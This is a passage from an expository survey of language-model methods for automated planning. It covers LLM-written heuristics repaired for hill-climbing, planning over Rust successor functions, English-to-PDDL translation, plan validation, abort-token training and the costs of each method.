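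With a good enough heuristic, a search doesn't need to keep a list of alternatives. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) aimed for heuristics that never leave hill-climbing stuck. They call a heuristic *direct* if every non-goal state that hill-climbing can reach has a next state with a lower estimate.

A program checked each candidate heuristic on the training tasks. When it found a state with no better successor, it stopped and gave the language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that state, its estimate and the estimates of its successors. The model then wrote a new version of the heuristic.

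One such failure involved the Blocksworld deadlock with A on C, B on D, and a goal that swaps A and B. The shortest plan has six actions, counting lifting and setting down separately. The first heuristic gave the start an estimate of 4, for two actions per misplaced block. It detected the deadlock only after the arm lifted a block. It then subtracted 1 for the lifted block and added 2 for the deadlock, so the estimate rose to 5 whichever block the arm lifted, and hill-climbing got stuck at the start. The final version detects the deadlock at the start, so the estimate begins at 6 and falls to 5 after the first lift.

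On 900 test tasks in ten domains, hill-climbing with these heuristics solved an average of 623. Greedy best-first search solved 573 with the best of 25 candidates per domain and 298 with the FF heuristic. Only one of the 2,700 hill-climbing runs got stuck, and the other failures came from the five-minute time limit.

The same study shows what a complete search adds and what it costs, because Pereira and colleagues ran the best-of-25 heuristics both ways.

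| Domain (90 tasks each) | Greedy best-first search | Hill-climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 84 | 90 |
| Spanner | 66 | 79 |
| Miconic | 83 | 7 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 0 |

In Blocksworld and Spanner, these heuristics were good enough that keeping alternatives only slowed the planner down. In Miconic and Sokoban, hill-climbing nearly always failed when it kept no alternatives.

With the repaired heuristics, hill-climbing solved almost every test task without a fallback, but the test tasks differed from the training tasks only in size and were not chosen to make the heuristics fail. The checks covered only small tasks, for at most 30 seconds each, so they prove nothing about other tasks. An adversary who found one state with no better successor could stop hill-climbing there. A planner could guard against this by switching to a complete search whenever hill-climbing gets stuck.

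### Problems written as ordinary code

The planners above need problems described in PDDL, a formal language that can't easily express some of them. Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, described problems in the programming language Rust instead. A person specifies the start state and writes two functions, one that lists the possible next states and one that tests for the goal. A language model reads the code and writes a heuristic for the problem.

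The first GPT-4.1 heuristic to compile solved 207 of 360 competition tasks involving numbers, and a combination of ten solved 247. The best single standard heuristic solved 217. A combination of six standard methods solved 295, but Tuisov and colleagues note that its developers had chosen the six based on their results on the same tasks. The newer GPT-5.1 did worse, solving 158 with a single heuristic and 220 with ten.

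The method also worked on a version of Pac-Man with predictable ghosts, a game that is hard to write in PDDL. Ten heuristics together solved 16 of 20 levels, compared with 14 for a simple hand-written estimate and 1 for breadth-first search. In medicine, *Personalized Medication Planning via Direct Domain Modeling* used the same approach to plan with at least 28 drugs, while earlier planning methods could handle no more than seven.

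Numeric variables can make the set of states infinite, and greedy best-first search is then no longer guaranteed to find a plan when one exists. Suppose a counter starts at 0, each action adds or subtracts 1, and the goal is −2. If the heuristic's estimate halves each time the counter goes up, the search will explore 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, even though subtracting 1 twice reaches the goal.

### Translating the problem for a solver

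A language model can also translate a problem from ordinary English into PDDL and leave all the planning to a solver. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with direct planning on 200 Blocksworld problems of 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, each of the three models tested was right at most 20% of the time when planning directly. As a translator, Gemini 3 Flash was right every time, even with 100 blocks.

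The second figure measures translation more than planning. The solver ran out of time on large problems, so the researchers counted a translation as a success if it matched the correct file. They also supplied the file that defines the actions, so the model had to translate only the start state and goal. Corrêa and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that not all models are this weak at planning directly.

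A weaker translator, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was right more than 70% of the time on problems with up to 80 blocks but only 30% of the time at 100. Of its faulty translations, 64% contained extra facts about the initial state and 57% left out part of the goal. When given the description one sentence at a time, it was right every time at 100 blocks, so the length of the description caused the errors.

Splitting the text does not help when a single sentence, such as "all even-numbered blocks out of 10,000 are in one stack", stands for thousands of facts. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues had the model write a short program that generates the PDDL file. This way, the strongest models made no errors on the test problems, and their reasoning did not get longer as the problems grew.

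### Rejecting bad plans

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator such as VAL, the standard tool for PDDL, starts from the initial state and, for each action in the plan, checks that the action is possible and updates the state. It tests the goal at the end. A plan of 1,000 steps needs about 1,000 checks, however many other plans exist.

A validator ensures that every accepted plan works, but it doesn't ensure that the planner will find one. Corrêa and colleagues used the validator VAL in their tests of frontier models, and even the best model failed to solve about a third of the tasks.

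Retrying helps if attempts fail independently. If each has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time. If the planner applies the same wrong rule every time, ten attempts are no better than one. No number of rejected plans can prove that a problem has no solution.

### Teaching a model to notice illegal steps

Feng, Zhong and colleagues built part of the checking into the planner in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (October 2026). They added training examples that each consist of a correct partial plan, one illegal step and an "abort" token. Training rewarded only predicting the abort token, so the model learned to recognise the illegal step without learning to make it. When the trained model produces this token, an outside program discards the attempt and starts again.

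The check requires the model to consider two consecutive states together. Suppose a graph has edges 1→2 and 3→4 but not 1→4 or 3→2. If the model scored the previous and current nodes separately and added the scores, the two legal steps would have the same combined score as the two illegal ones, so no cut-off could separate the legal steps from the illegal ones.

The trained networks combined the two. After an illegal step, they assigned the abort token a probability of 99%. That probability fell below 1% when the researchers blocked attention to the previous node or replaced that node with one that made the step legal.

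On graphs, the share of valid answers rose from 95–98% to about 99%, with fewer than 1.1 attempts per problem. In mazes, it rose by 9 percentage points. In Blocksworld with eight or nine blocks, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved from 70% to 93%. But the added examples meant nine times as many training updates, and an ordinary model with that many updates was only about 7 points behind.

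The abort token marks illegal steps, so a legal step into a dead end, like pushing A up in the Sokoban room, may not trigger it. In the mazes, 20–23% of answers ended in the wrong place whether or not the model had abort training.

On Countdown, the method reduced the failure rate only from 59% to 51%, despite averaging 3.7 attempts. In about half of the remaining failures, the model used a number that was no longer available, but the abort examples contained only wrong arithmetic. The ecological account would predict this, but wrong arithmetic caused about as many failures, so unfamiliar errors were not the only problem. Feng and colleagues tested their models on problems much like those in training, so it is unknown whether the detector would work on different kinds of problems.

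### Costs and remaining failures

Direct planning by a frontier model uses the most computation per problem. Corrêa and colleagues report that classical planners typically solve their tasks within seconds on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory and must reason through each new task from scratch. Valmeekam et al. (2025) evaluated OpenAI's o1 in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* and found that other ways of using computation did just as well for the same money.

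A heuristic requires calls to the language model only during development. For the 90 test tasks in one domain, direct planning takes 90 model calls, choosing among 25 candidate heuristics takes 25, and the repair loop of Pereira and colleagues took 3.4 on average. Evaluating the candidates took about 206 processor-hours per domain with the older 25-candidate method and 11 minutes with the repair loop. Language-model fees for the 2025 heuristics were about $7.

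| Method | When the language model runs | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning with a validator | Every attempt at every problem | No valid plan found; unsolvable problems not recognised |
| Abort token with retry | Every attempt at every problem | Dead ends, and illegal steps the model misses |
| Written heuristic with complete search | While developing the heuristic | Too little time or memory; wrongly infinite estimates |
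| Translation for a solver | Once per problem | Wrong translations; too little time or memory |

These savings depend on many problems coming from one domain and on a correct formal description of that domain. For a single unusual problem, a person may take longer to write the description than a frontier model would take to plan directly.

An error in the description also gets past both the search and the validator. Suppose a translation of the car-wash problem requires the person, but not the car, to be at the car wash. Then "walk there and wash the car" is a valid plan, so a complete search can return it, and a validator that reads the same description will accept it.

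Jiang and colleagues could detect wrong translations because they had the correct files, which a real user would not have. Katz and colleagues observe that most translation systems use VAL to catch syntax errors but rarely check for missing preconditions or unintended effects. They suggest that people and language models write the descriptions together, using separate tools to test and repair them.
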